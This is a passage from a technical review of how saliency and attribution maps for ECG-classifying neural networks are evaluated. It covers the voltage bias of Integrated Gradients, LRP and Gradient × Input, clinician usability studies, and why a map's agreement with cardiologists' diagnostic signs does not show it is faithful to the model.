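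Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, examined saliency within the heartbeat but used no masks. They gave 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals, 200 each with atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block and normal rhythm, to a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They computed signed importances with Integrated Gradients, using a flat line as the baseline, averaged them over heartbeats and patients, and compared the average beat with the textbook criteria.

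Much of what the saliency explanations highlighted matched cardiologists' diagnostic signs. For left bundle branch block, the QRS complex had the most positive importance. In normal recordings, a T wave pointing the same way as the QRS complex counted strongly against the block, and a visible P wave counted strongly against atrial fibrillation. The results were similar on PTB-XL, a dataset recorded in Germany with different equipment. Bender and colleagues concluded that the network had learned features similar to textbook knowledge.

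Without a mask, however, Bender and colleagues had no fixed standard for deciding whether a map had failed. In atrial fibrillation, the maps were hottest at the R peaks, although cardiologists look for missing P waves and an irregular rhythm. Bender and colleagues assumed that the network was using the distances between the peaks, which a heatmap cannot confirm. For left bundle branch block, average importance in leads V4 to V6 was close to zero, although cardiologists look for a notched R wave in V5 and V6, among other leads. They took this to mean that the network might not have learned that sign. Several versions of LRP also gave different maps of the same recordings, and Bender and colleagues preferred Integrated Gradients because its results were the most distinct.

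### Thirteen methods on four conditions

Gumpfer and colleagues used a score instead of this kind of reading. They applied 13 methods to the same four networks and the same correctly classified PTB-XL recordings, so differences between the scores for one condition come from the methods, not the network.

They also measured how closely each map follows the trace, using Spearman's rank correlation between the sizes of the voltage and the importance at each point. The correlation is 1 if importance always increases with distance from the zero line, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives this correlation, averaged over the four conditions, and the normalized coverage for each condition, where 0% is chance. The methods are ordered by their worst score.

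| Method | Correlation with voltage | AV block (%) | Ischemia (%) | Right bundle branch block (%) | Left bundle branch block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 31.0 | −2.9 | 12.3 | 27.8 |
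| GradSHAP | 0.33 | 32.6 | −5.5 | 80.9 | 75.8 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.43 | 60.8 | −6.9 | 44.5 | 93.3 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 65.8 | 0.9 | −11.2 | 6.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| SmoothGrad × Input | 0.65 | −7.6 | −33.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
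| The recording itself | 1.00 | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Four of these methods are new to this report. GradSHAP and DeepSHAP are fast approximations of SHAP that compare the recording with one or more baselines. LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the recording, whereas SmoothGrad takes the average.

Nine of the 13 methods score below chance on at least one condition. Ischemia is the worst condition for every method except VarGrad, which does worst on right bundle branch block. A good score on the bundle branch blocks does not predict a good score on ischemia. LRP-ε, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients have the highest scores on right bundle branch block, but all three score below chance on ischemia.

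Most of the methods that multiply by the input did better than chance on AV block, despite its low voltage. Gumpfer and colleagues write that these methods give the PR interval almost no importance, but in their coverage figures LRP-ε placed 50.4% of its importance inside the AV block mask, compared with 34.0% for a random map. Gradient × Input, GradSHAP and DeepSHAP placed even more there, and only Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad × Input fell below chance. The claim that these methods miss low-voltage signs therefore rests mainly on one condition, ischemia.

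The three SIGN variants and Gradient × Input are the only methods above chance throughout. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that SIGN is their own method and say that every method went through the same openly released procedure. The ranking still depends on whether methods are compared by worst or average score, since SmoothGrad × SIGN is second by worst score but eleventh by average. The evidence is stronger for LRP-ε with SIGN, which has the highest score on both measures. Ischemia is the only condition on which a SIGN variant scores best.

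Grad-CAM, which did best in the 2022 comparison, is not among the 13 methods. All four networks share one architecture, so the scores could differ on another.

### Why importance follows the voltage

Gradient × Input shows the effect most simply. Suppose that an R peak is 1.0 millivolt (mV) high and a point on a raised ST segment is at 0.1 mV. Suppose also that the network is four times as sensitive to the ST point, with a derivative of 4 there and 1 at the R peak. The three formulas then give:

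| | R peak | ST point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Gradient × SIGN | (+1) × 1 = 1 | (+1) × 4 = 4 |

Multiplying the derivative by the input reverses the order, ranking the R peak above the ST point. The ST point would need a derivative more than ten times that of the R peak to rank higher. With SIGN, the height of the peak no longer matters.

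SIGN also keeps evidence at negative voltages that the derivative alone would lose. Suppose that ischemia has pushed a point on the ST segment down to −0.1 mV and that a deeper drop would raise the network's score. The derivative is then negative, say −4, and the filter for positive values removes the point from a map of signed derivatives. SIGN multiplies −4 by −1, so the point counts as strong evidence for ischemia. Losing this evidence is probably why plain gradient falls below chance on ischemia, even though voltage has little influence on its map (the correlation is only 0.07).

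Integrated Gradients multiplies the network's sensitivity to each point by that point's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is a flat line at zero, a point where the trace touches zero gets no importance, however sensitive the network is there.

Changing the baseline changes which parts of an ECG the saliency scores can miss. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting ECG as the baseline, on the grounds that rest is the neutral state. In principle this should help with ischemia, since an R peak that is equally tall in both recordings cancels out, while a shifted ST segment does not. But the scores then depend on how the two traces line up vertically. If the baseline recording sits 0.3 mV too low, the multiplier for an ST point that is actually 0.1 mV above its resting level becomes 0.4 instead of 0.1, even though nothing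 in the heart has changed.

The same bias occurs in photographs, where black pixels have the value zero. Brocki (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, found that maps made with the Rectified Gradients method fail to highlight dark areas even when those areas are relevant to the classification. Rescaling the pixel values only moves the bias to another color. Brocki removed the bias by no longer multiplying by the input. Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023), in *SIGNed explanations*, introduced a method for images called SIGN, which still multiplies by the input's sign but ignores its size.

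The LRP-ε result is harder to explain, because the method should behave like Gradient × Input, yet on ischemia it scored −54.0% and Gradient × Input scored 15.5%. The proof by Ancona and colleagues that the two methods agree works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. At each unit, LRP uses the ratio of output to input, while the gradient uses the slope of the activation function. Both equal 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, so the two calculations match at every layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the same result in the limit as ε approaches zero.

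Gumpfer and colleagues used a large ε, equal to half the standard deviation of the input. An active unit with input z then passes on a fraction z/(z + ε) of its importance. With ε = 0.5, a unit with z = 4.5 passes on 90% and a unit with z = 0.5 passes on 50%. After five layers at these rates, 59% of the importance remains in the first case and 3% in the second. A large ε therefore favors strong signals at every layer, which may account for much of the gap between the two methods.

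Another explanation, from Gumpfer and colleagues, is that Gradient × Input does comparatively well because it subtracts no baseline. They conclude that multiplying by the input is less harmful on its own than in combination with a baseline. However, SmoothGrad × Input also has no baseline, and its score of −33.4% on ischemia in their table counts against this explanation.

Voltage alone also cannot produce scores of −30% or worse, because the recording itself, used as a saliency map, scored −4.8% on ischemia, close to chance. Methods that score so low must concentrate importance on the peaks much more than the voltages do. Multiplying by the input contributes to the failure, but the derivatives or the way importance passes through the layers must contribute too.

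SIGN has its own weakness near the zero line, where noise or the way the software centered the trace can determine whether a value is positive or negative. A tiny error there can turn evidence for a diagnosis into evidence against it.

This bias limits what we can conclude from earlier maps. Bender and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, the method whose importance scores correlated most strongly with voltage, so R peaks would tend to score high in almost any network. They also noticed that in several recordings with missed diagnoses, importance was concentrated where the trace drifted or was noisy, and concluded that these disturbances had distracted the network. They may be right, but the method would tend to highlight a drifting trace anyway because it is far from the zero line. Their finding about P waves is more robust, because the method gave P waves strong negative importance despite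 their low voltage.

Similar interpretations continue to appear. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* used Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and reports that 61.4% of the importance fell on the QRS complex, in line with clinical expectations. But a bias towards voltage would also place a large share there, because the QRS complex is the tallest part of the beat. The figure would be more informative alongside the corresponding share for the raw recording.

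### Changing the picture instead of the method

Two studies from 2026 left the attribution methods alone and changed what the maps are drawn on.

Dobiczek and colleagues transferred attribution maps from the twelve-lead ECG onto the three-dimensional path that CineECG produces. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal recordings, which it did with 83% accuracy, and computed an attribution map for each recording. At each moment, they added up the importance scores from all twelve leads and colored the matching point on the path with the total. On 20 recordings, the average Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' markings, rose from 0.47 on the twelve-lead trace to 0.56 on the path.

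A network trained directly on the three-dimensional path did less well, with an accuracy of 79% and a Dice score of 0.49 for its maps. The gain therefore comes from the transfer and not from the anatomical format alone.

Even so, the two scores are hard to compare. The experts marked the trace and the path separately, so each score has its own reference. Because Dobiczek and colleagues tuned the threshold, even a map with no information would score 0.47 if the experts marked 31% of the signal and 0.56 if they marked 39%. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap slightly (0.44 to 0.52 and 0.51 to 0.62).

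One of their examples shows the voltage problem in a single patient with a partial left bundle branch block. The Integrated Gradients map matched the expert well overall, with a Dice score of 0.71, but importance fell sharply in leads V5 and V6 where the trace crossed the zero line, and it stayed low over most of the T wave. Dobiczek and colleagues suspect that the gradients vanish at these crossings. With a flat-line baseline, though, the multiplication in Integrated Gradients would produce the same dips even if the gradients did not vanish. Adding up the leads makes the map look more coherent because the other leads are rarely all at zero at the same moment, but it does not recover the importance missing from individual leads.

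In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) changed the input itself. They studied the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A long QT interval can lead to torsades de pointes, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Doctors can judge the risk with a QT nomogram, a chart showing the interval's limit at each heart rate.

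Hutchinson and colleagues drew each heartbeat twice, once as an ordinary black trace and once with color filling the area under the QT interval. The color became warmer as the interval approached the limit on the nomogram. They trained two identical networks, one on each version, using 5,235 recordings from only 22 healthy volunteers who had taken drugs that can prolong the interval. They then tested both networks, without adjustment, on people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first visit included 873 people, 17 of them at risk.

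The color network detected risk much better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.903 against 0.719. Its maps also fell more often on the QT region for seven of the eight attribution methods at the first visit and for all eight at a follow-up visit. For the plain gradient, the localization score rose from 0.695 to 0.809. The color network's maps were more stable when the researchers slightly disturbed the input. The follow-up confirms that the result is repeatable, but it is not an independent test because it involved largely the same people.

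The localization may be better simply because the color fills roughly the region that the mask covers, so a network that responds to color will produce maps that land in the mask. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that their mask only approximates the QT interval, and that the colors contain the same rule that produced the risk labels. They propose a control with an arbitrary color scheme, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the clinical design. So far, the study shows that changing the input can move the maps towards the region an expert would choose, but not that the network has learned to judge the T wave.

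Hutchinson and colleagues also measured faithfulness by altering the parts a map ranked as important and recording how far the predicted risk fell. The color network's maps also seemed far better on this measure at first, but much of that advantage came from the network detecting more of the at-risk heartbeats. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the color network's maps still had better localization and stability for six of seven methods, but they were no longer more faithful overall, and for three methods they were less faithful.

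### What clinicians thought of the maps

A saliency map can agree with a diagnostic sign and still not be useful. A cardiologist who has already seen the raised ST segment gains little from a heatmap that highlights it, and might gain more from one that points to something overlooked. Few studies have examined whether the maps are useful. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review by Salih and colleagues in which only 11% of the cardiology studies had clinicians judge the explanations, and 43% did not assess the quality of the explanations at all.

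In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians reviewed ECGs from 100 patients with chest pain and judged how likely each patient was to have a blocked coronary artery. They then saw the network's heatmap and rated its clinical relevance and helpfulness separately, from −3 to +3. The average ratings were slightly positive, at 0.96 for relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. The clinicians' confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71.

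We can't attribute that confidence to the maps. The clinicians had already formed their own opinions, and their accuracy was close to the network's, so they may have trusted predictions that matched what they saw. To separate the effect of the maps from the effect of this agreement, a study would need a group of clinicians who saw the predictions without the maps.

The clinicians also noticed that the maps often emphasized leads I and aVL when the obvious ST changes were in other leads. Comparing the maps with Gumpfer and colleagues' masks would not reveal this error, because those masks are the same for every lead. Riek and colleagues suspect that the error occurs because the network's filters mix the leads.

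*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023) tested Grad-CAM maps for a network that predicted a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot normally do. The network was right 74% of the time. Two physicians, with backgrounds in general medicine, diabetes and hormonal disorders, examined the maps, including those for the 15 normal recordings that the network had classified with the most certainty. They expected the maps to highlight the same part of the QRS complex in each beat, but this usually did not happen, and they could not link the highlighted areas to any consistent feature. They judged the maps not useful in the clinic and had less confidence in the network after seeing them.

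This result concerns only the maps' usefulness, because sex has no agreed diagnostic sign to compare them with. The researchers blame the explanation method more than the network for the physicians' poor impression. But other networks had exceeded 84% on the same data, and the physicians suspected that this one was reacting to noise. If they were right, a map that lowered their confidence in the network was useful, because more trust is good only when the model is reliable.

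Doctors can also like a type of map without finding it accurate. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred saliency maps to counterfactuals, which show how a recording would have to change to alter the network's answer. They said the maps corresponded more clearly to the way they read ECGs. This suggests that doctors will tend to find such maps convincing, whether or not the maps are faithful.

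*Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025) compared expert opinion with a test on the model. The network measured intervals and amplitudes instead of diagnosing disease. Medical experts assessed maps from nine methods, and the researchers separately altered the input to see how the network's output changed. The experts' assessments and the test results differed considerably on which methods were good. Some methods were clearly inferior, and the best one depended on what the network was measuring. Storås and colleagues recommend trying several methods for each task.

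None of these studies measured whether heatmaps lead to better decisions. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) proposes a randomized trial in which clinicians see the network's predictions either alone or with an explanation. It would compare how accurate the clinicians' diagnoses are, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they overrule the network when it is wrong.

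## What a match or a mismatch says about the model

When a saliency map highlights the PR interval in a patient with AV block, it matches the sign a cardiologist would use. This match is evidence that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network relied on, only if the network did rely on the PR interval. If the network relied on something else, a faithful map would highlight that instead, and the match would count against the map.

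### Four combinations of model and map

The network either uses the diagnostic sign or doesn't, and the map either marks the sign or doesn't.

| | Map marks the sign (high score) | Map marks something else (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the sign | The map is right about the network | The map misses what the network uses |
| Network uses something else | The map hides what the network uses | The map may be right about the network, or wrong in some other way |

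An agreement score measures whether a saliency map matches the cardiologists' sign, but not whether the network uses that sign. A high score can come from a faithful map of a network that uses the sign or from a misleading map of a network that doesn't. A low score could mean that the map is poor, or that the map is good and the network has found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the evidence the network is meant to use. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that a single low value on their own coverage measure could mean either that the model ignores the region or that the explanation method fails to show the model using it.

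Many networks will fall between the two rows because they use the sign together with other evidence. A faithful map of such a network must place some importance outside the mask, so a map with a perfect score would be inaccurate.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that an annotator can outline a tumor but not what a model relied on. If the model relies on the tissue around the tumor, a faithful map highlights that tissue and is therefore poorly localized. A map that highlights the tumor is well localized even though it is unfaithful.

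Brain scans provide a real case in which nobody knows which row applies. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumor apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. The networks recognized pituitary tumors more than 94% of the time, yet the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumor in fewer than 13% of those images. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to mark the tumor accurately. But earlier research showed that the tumor type can be predicted from parts of these same images outside the tumor, partly because of how people selected the slices. The networks may therefore have relied on those parts, and the maps may have been right. Akter and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

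Researchers can find out which row a network is in by planting the shortcut themselves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. In one version, they added a square in the corner and matched its color to the correct answer in up to 95% of the training images. When they tested the garment and the square separately, the networks trained with the square depended on it more than on the garment. Some maps of these networks highlighted the square, so they were faithful even though they disagreed with the human reference, the outline of the garment.

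Dembinsky and colleagues next tried to correct the networks by penalizing them during training whenever their maps placed importance outside the garment. This raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer rose by at most 1.6 points. The penalty had mostly taught the networks to produce maps that agree with people. Adding training images with everything except the garment removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Akter and colleagues saw something similar with a training method that rewards consistent maps. The share of hottest points inside the tumor rose from 27% to 36%, but on three tests of faithfulness, the new network did better on one, the old network did better on another, and they tied on the third.

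These experiments rely on deliberate training that most ECG networks don't undergo. The next two examples show that a good score is possible without it, and even without a network.

### Agreement without a model

Gumpfer and colleagues' second baseline uses the recording itself as the saliency map, so it needs no network. On right bundle branch block, its normalized coverage was 42.3%, higher than that of three of the 13 real attribution methods (SmoothGrad × SIGN, SmoothGrad and VarGrad).

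For right bundle branch block, the mask covers the tall QRS complex, so about 61% of the positive voltage lies inside it, compared with 32% of the importance in a random map. For left bundle branch block, voltage alone scores only 21.5%, perhaps because that condition produces deep downward waves in V1 and V2, which the filter for positive values removes. Voltage alone provides little agreement on average over the four conditions, as Gumpfer and colleagues conclude, but a test on only right bundle branch block would have found considerable agreement.

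The recording at least belongs to the patient whose diagnosis the map is supposed to explain. Mehari and colleagues tested methods that don't use any individual prediction, and one of them did better than almost every other method.

Their study uses named features instead of heatmaps. From the hundreds of measurements that the University of Glasgow's ECG software produces, they chose 117 that a cardiologist would typically consider, such as the duration of the PR interval or the height of the R wave in lead V5. They took PTB-XL recordings labeled with only one of three conditions and added an equal number of healthy recordings. The totals were 1,592 for first-degree AV block, 1,074 for right bundle branch block and 1,072 for left bundle branch block. They then used twenty methods to rank the features by importance for telling recordings with a condition from healthy ones.

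Fifteen of the methods explain a trained model. The models were logistic regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees, a small deep network and a Gaussian process. Some rankings come from the model's own parameters, and others from SHAP, LIME or permutation, which shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls. The other five use only the data. The chi-square test, for example, measures how unlikely the difference between sick and healthy patients in a single feature would be if that feature were unrelated to the diagnosis.

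The score compares each method's top five features with the cardiologists' list. The first place is worth 5 points, the second 4, and so on down to 1, and a method collects the points for every place occupied by a feature on the list:

Score = 100 · (points collected) / 15

A ranking with listed features in first, second and fourth place gets 100 · (5 + 4 + 2) / 15, or about 73. A random ranking would average about 6 for right bundle branch block, whose list has seven of the 117 features, and about 12 for left bundle branch block, whose list has fourteen. Mehari and colleagues also computed a more lenient score, which accepts any feature that correlates strongly with one on the list.

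| Method | Explains | Right block | Left block | Left block, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, own weights | Model | 93 | 33 | 60 |
| Chi-square test | Data only | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Random forest, LIME | Model | 82 | 33 | 92 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | Model | 82 | 22 | 66 |
| Deep network, SHAP | Model | 81 | 15 | 71 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | Model | 80 | 33 | 75 |
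| Random forest, own ranking | Model | 79 | 31 | 97 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Data only | 73 | 33 | 80 |
| Random forest, SHAP | Model | 72 | 33 | 94 |
| Boosted trees, SHAP | Model | 67 | 33 | 93 |
| Gaussian process | Model | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| ReliefF | Data only | 60 | 13 | 93 |
| Logistic regression, permutation | Model | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted trees, permutation | Model | 43 | 33 | 60 |
| Boosted trees, LIME | Model | 38 | 45 | 61 |
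| Random forest, permutation | Model | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Maximum relevance, minimum redundancy | Data only | 33 | 33 | 73 |
| Neighbourhood component analysis | Data only | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| Deep network, LIME | Model | 28 | 2 | 66 |
| Deep network, permutation | Model | 10 | 0 | 5 |

On right bundle branch block, the chi-square test scored 87, second only to logistic regression's own weights. All but the fourth of its top five features were on the cardiologists' list. It scored well because the listed features differ greatly between the two groups. QRS duration alone separates them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. The test's high score cannot come from faithfulness to a model, because the test doesn't explain one.

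An explanation that cannot change when the model changes is no use for checking a particular model. The chi-square test has this problem, because it would return the same ranking for the random forest, the deep network, and a model that had learned a shortcut. A defender of agreement scores might reply that a good model will usually learn the features that best separate the groups, so a method that finds those features will usually be right about the model too. That is a reasonable guess about models in general, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut in a particular model.

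The lowest scores in the table also deserve some suspicion. Mehari and colleagues conclude that the permutation methods performed poorly, and they did recover the cardiologists' list poorly. But all five models classified left bundle branch block with 100% accuracy on the test recordings, and many of the features carry much the same information. If shuffling any one feature causes no errors, the model can do without any single feature. The score of 0 for logistic regression and the deep network may therefore describe those models correctly.

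### When the sign is one clue among several

First-degree AV block should be the cleanest test, because its list has only one entry, the PR interval, and no other feature correlates strongly with it. But all 20 methods ranked the PR interval first, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. Those methods include permutation on the deep network, which scored 10 on right bundle branch block, and all five methods that use only the data.

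The models probably weren't relying on the PR interval alone, either. The five models classified 94% to 98% of the recordings correctly. Applied to the Glasgow software's measurements of the interval, the guideline's cutoff of 200 ms would classify about 84% correctly, and the best possible cutoff, 184 ms, would classify 88% correctly. By those measurements, 236 of the 796 recordings labeled as AV block have a PR interval of 200 ms or less, so they don't meet the definition of the condition. One is listed at 26 ms, which is physiologically impossible. Among the 796 healthy recordings, 23 exceed 200 ms. Mehari and colleagues presume that the software measured the interval differently from the cardiologists who assigned the labels.

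The rankings suggest that the extra accuracy comes from features that help predict the label but aren't part of the definition of AV block. Nine of the 20 methods put QRS duration in their top five, and eight included the height of the T wave in lead I. The QRS complex averaged 113 ms in the patients with AV block and 92 ms in the healthy group. In lead I, 99% of the healthy recordings had a single upright T wave, compared with 52% of the AV block recordings. If a network trained on the raw trace learned to use the same features, a faithful heatmap would place some of its importance on the QRS complex and the T wave, and scoring it against Gumpfer and colleagues' mask over the PR interval would treat that as error.

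For left bundle branch block, the shape of the T wave was among the top five features for 12 of the 20 methods in lead I and 10 in lead V6. Mehari and colleagues call this surprising because, they say, clinicians don't use the T wave to diagnose the condition. Their list of diagnostic signs comes from a textbook they chose for its simplicity, but the guideline criteria from Surawicz and colleagues include the T wave. The ranking therefore matches the guideline more closely than the textbook.

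It also makes sense physiologically. When the simulated heart in *A personalized real-time virtual model of whole heart electrophysiology* loses all conduction into the left bundle branch, the QRS complex widens to 150 ms and the T waves invert in leads I, aVL, V5 and V6. One fault produces both changes, so QRS duration and T-wave shape in lead I are strongly correlated (−0.82) in Mehari and colleagues' data.

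When features are this closely linked, the phrase "what the model uses" becomes ambiguous. Suppose that a wide QRS complex and an inverted T wave always occur together, and that a model's output depends only on the T wave. SHAP has to estimate what the model would output given the QRS duration but not the T wave. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the two common ways to do this conditional and interventional.

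The conditional approach fills in the missing T wave with values that are likely given the QRS duration. A wide QRS complex then implies an inverted T wave, so if the QRS duration is revealed first, the expected output moves all the way to the model's actual output, and revealing the T wave afterwards changes nothing. The T wave gets all the credit if it is revealed first. Averaging over both orders gives each feature half the credit, although the model doesn't use the QRS duration. The interventional approach fills in the missing T wave from other patients, whatever their QRS duration, so revealing the QRS duration changes nothing in either order and it gets zero credit.

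Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and interventional approaches agree only when the features are independent. The conditional version would look better against Mehari and colleagues' list because it credits the QRS duration, but the interventional version is the right one for finding out which features this particular model uses.

The scores depend a lot on these links. On left bundle branch block, the chi-square test's score rises from 33 to 100 under the lenient score, which also counts correlated features, and the score of the random forest's own ranking rises from 31 to 97. Some of this increase is expected because 42 of the 117 features now qualify, so a random ranking would average 36.

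A feature can also be on the cardiologists' list and carry almost no information by itself. Two of the fourteen features for left bundle branch block, the R wave in lead I and a second R peak in lead V6, separate the sick from the healthy no better than chance. The Gaussian process, which had the best strict score on this condition, ranked one of them second and got 27 of its 60 points from that placement. The feature might matter in combination with others, but the model would have received the points whether or not it does.

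The features a model should use also change with the task, while the list stays the same. In an earlier study by the same group, the models had to distinguish each condition from the other two as well as from healthy hearts. For left bundle branch block, none of the five most common top features were among the five from the simpler task. Even QRS duration was absent, probably because right bundle branch block also widens the QRS complex. The earlier study did not put the features on a common scale, which may explain part of the difference.

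Heatmaps are also ambiguous because one location can hold several features. All seven features listed for right bundle branch block lie in the QRS complex. One is its duration, and the other six are heights or depths of particular waves. If a heatmap highlights the QRS complex, the network could be responding to its duration or to tall R waves, which are a sign of a thickened left ventricle rather than a block. Since Gumpfer and colleagues use the same mask for both bundle branch blocks, a heatmap could get a perfect score even if the network were using features of the block on the other side.

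### How much a match should count

A match is evidence for a method to the extent that an unfaithful method would probably have failed. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

Likelihood ratio = P(match if the method is faithful) / P(match if it is not)

The odds that the method is faithful after seeing a match are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the match doesn't change the odds.

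The following numbers are made up. Suppose we are 90% sure that the network uses the diagnostic sign. A faithful map matches the sign 95% of the time if the network uses it and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so it matches with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A map that just follows the voltage would usually match on a bundle branch block, which has a tall QRS complex, and rarely on ischemia. Before the test, we consider it equally likely that the map is faithful and that it just follows the voltage.

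| Made-up example | Bundle branch block | Ischemia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the map is faithful | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance of a match if the map follows the voltage | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| Probability that the map is faithful after a match | 52% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a mismatch | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Probability that the map is faithful after a mismatch | 41% | 13% |

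A match on bundle branch block raises our confidence only from 50% to 52%, which hardly justifies running the experiment. A match on ischemia raises it to 90%. Ischemia is the better test because its sign has low voltage, so a saliency map that simply highlights high voltage would miss it.

What we can conclude from a mismatch depends heavily on what we already believe about the network. If we are only 50% sure that it uses the ST segment, we should expect a faithful map to match half the time. A match on ischemia still raises the probability of faithfulness to 83%, but a mismatch lowers it only to 36%, because a mismatch could also mean that the network doesn't use the ST segment.

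The advantage of the low-voltage sign holds only against this rival. A method biased towards low-voltage parts of the trace would pass a low-voltage test because of that bias. VarGrad may be such a method, since the importance it assigns tends to fall as voltage rises, and it did best of all 13 methods on AV block but worse than chance on right bundle branch block. Testing both high-voltage and low-voltage signs guards against both biases, but not against a method that, like the chi-square test, responds to whatever separates the sick from the healthy in the data. Such a method could match on every condition, and the likelihood ratio against it would be close to 1 throughout.

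### Holding the model fixed

Gumpfer and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. All 13 methods explained the same network and the same recordings, so when LRP-ε with SIGN places 63.8% of its importance on the ST segment and ordinary LRP-ε places 4.6%, the gap must come from the methods. They argue that methods which disagree this much cannot all be tracking the network equally well, so the ranking is informative even if the absolute scores are not.

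The first half of this argument is sound, and it rules out the network as the reason a method scored low. But it doesn't establish which of the two maps is better. If the network detects ischemia from the ST segment, the map with 63.8% there is closer to the truth. If it has learned some correlate in the QRS complex, the map with 4.6% may be closer, in which case ranking the maps by agreement would put them in the wrong order.

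Disagreement supports a ranking by faithfulness only if we assume that the network uses the sign. Gumpfer and colleagues give three reasons to think it does: the networks are accurate, the analysis includes only correct diagnoses, and earlier research on the same architecture found that importance fell broadly on the leads that guidelines recommend. The first two are weak because a network that relies on a shortcut can also be accurate and make correct diagnoses, as the brain scans illustrate. The third holds only if attribution maps show what the network uses, which is the point in dispute. It also concerns leads rather than moments, and the leads that best show the ST segment also show the QRS complex.

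The argument also assumes that the methods measure the same thing. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that they often disagreed and that data scientists had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because some measure less well than others.

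Ancona and colleagues' investor example already illustrated this for the plain gradient and Gradient × Input. Koenen and Wright's example adds the choice of baseline. They trained a network to predict a sum of several terms, one of which is x₂, a variable with an average of 2. For a case in which x₂ equals 2, three methods give x₂ different importances, all of them correct. The plain gradient gives about 1, and Gradient × Input gives about 2. Integrated Gradients with the average case as its baseline gives about 0, because x₂ is at its average in this case.

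Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed". They argue that every method depends on choices such as the baseline and the meaning of a missing feature, so preferring one method to another means preferring one set of choices. That goes too far if it means that no method can be wrong, because a method can still fail to answer the question it is meant to answer. But a disagreement between two methods shows that one has failed only if both were meant to answer the same question. LRP-ε and its SIGN variant were not, since SIGN ignores the size of the voltages by design.

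If the network detects ischemia from the ST segment, the comparison supports the conclusion that ordinary LRP-ε is the wrong method for a doctor who wants the map to show where the evidence lies. Checking whether the network uses the ST segment takes an experiment on the network itself, such as flattening the segment and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

Holding the model fixed doesn't help when all the methods agree. Gumpfer and colleagues concede that if every method highlighted the same region outside the guideline, they couldn't tell a shortcut in the network from a bias that all the methods share. Agreement on the right region could also come from a shared bias. All 20 of Mehari and colleagues' methods ranked the PR interval first, including five that had no model to explain.

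## Testing the map against the model

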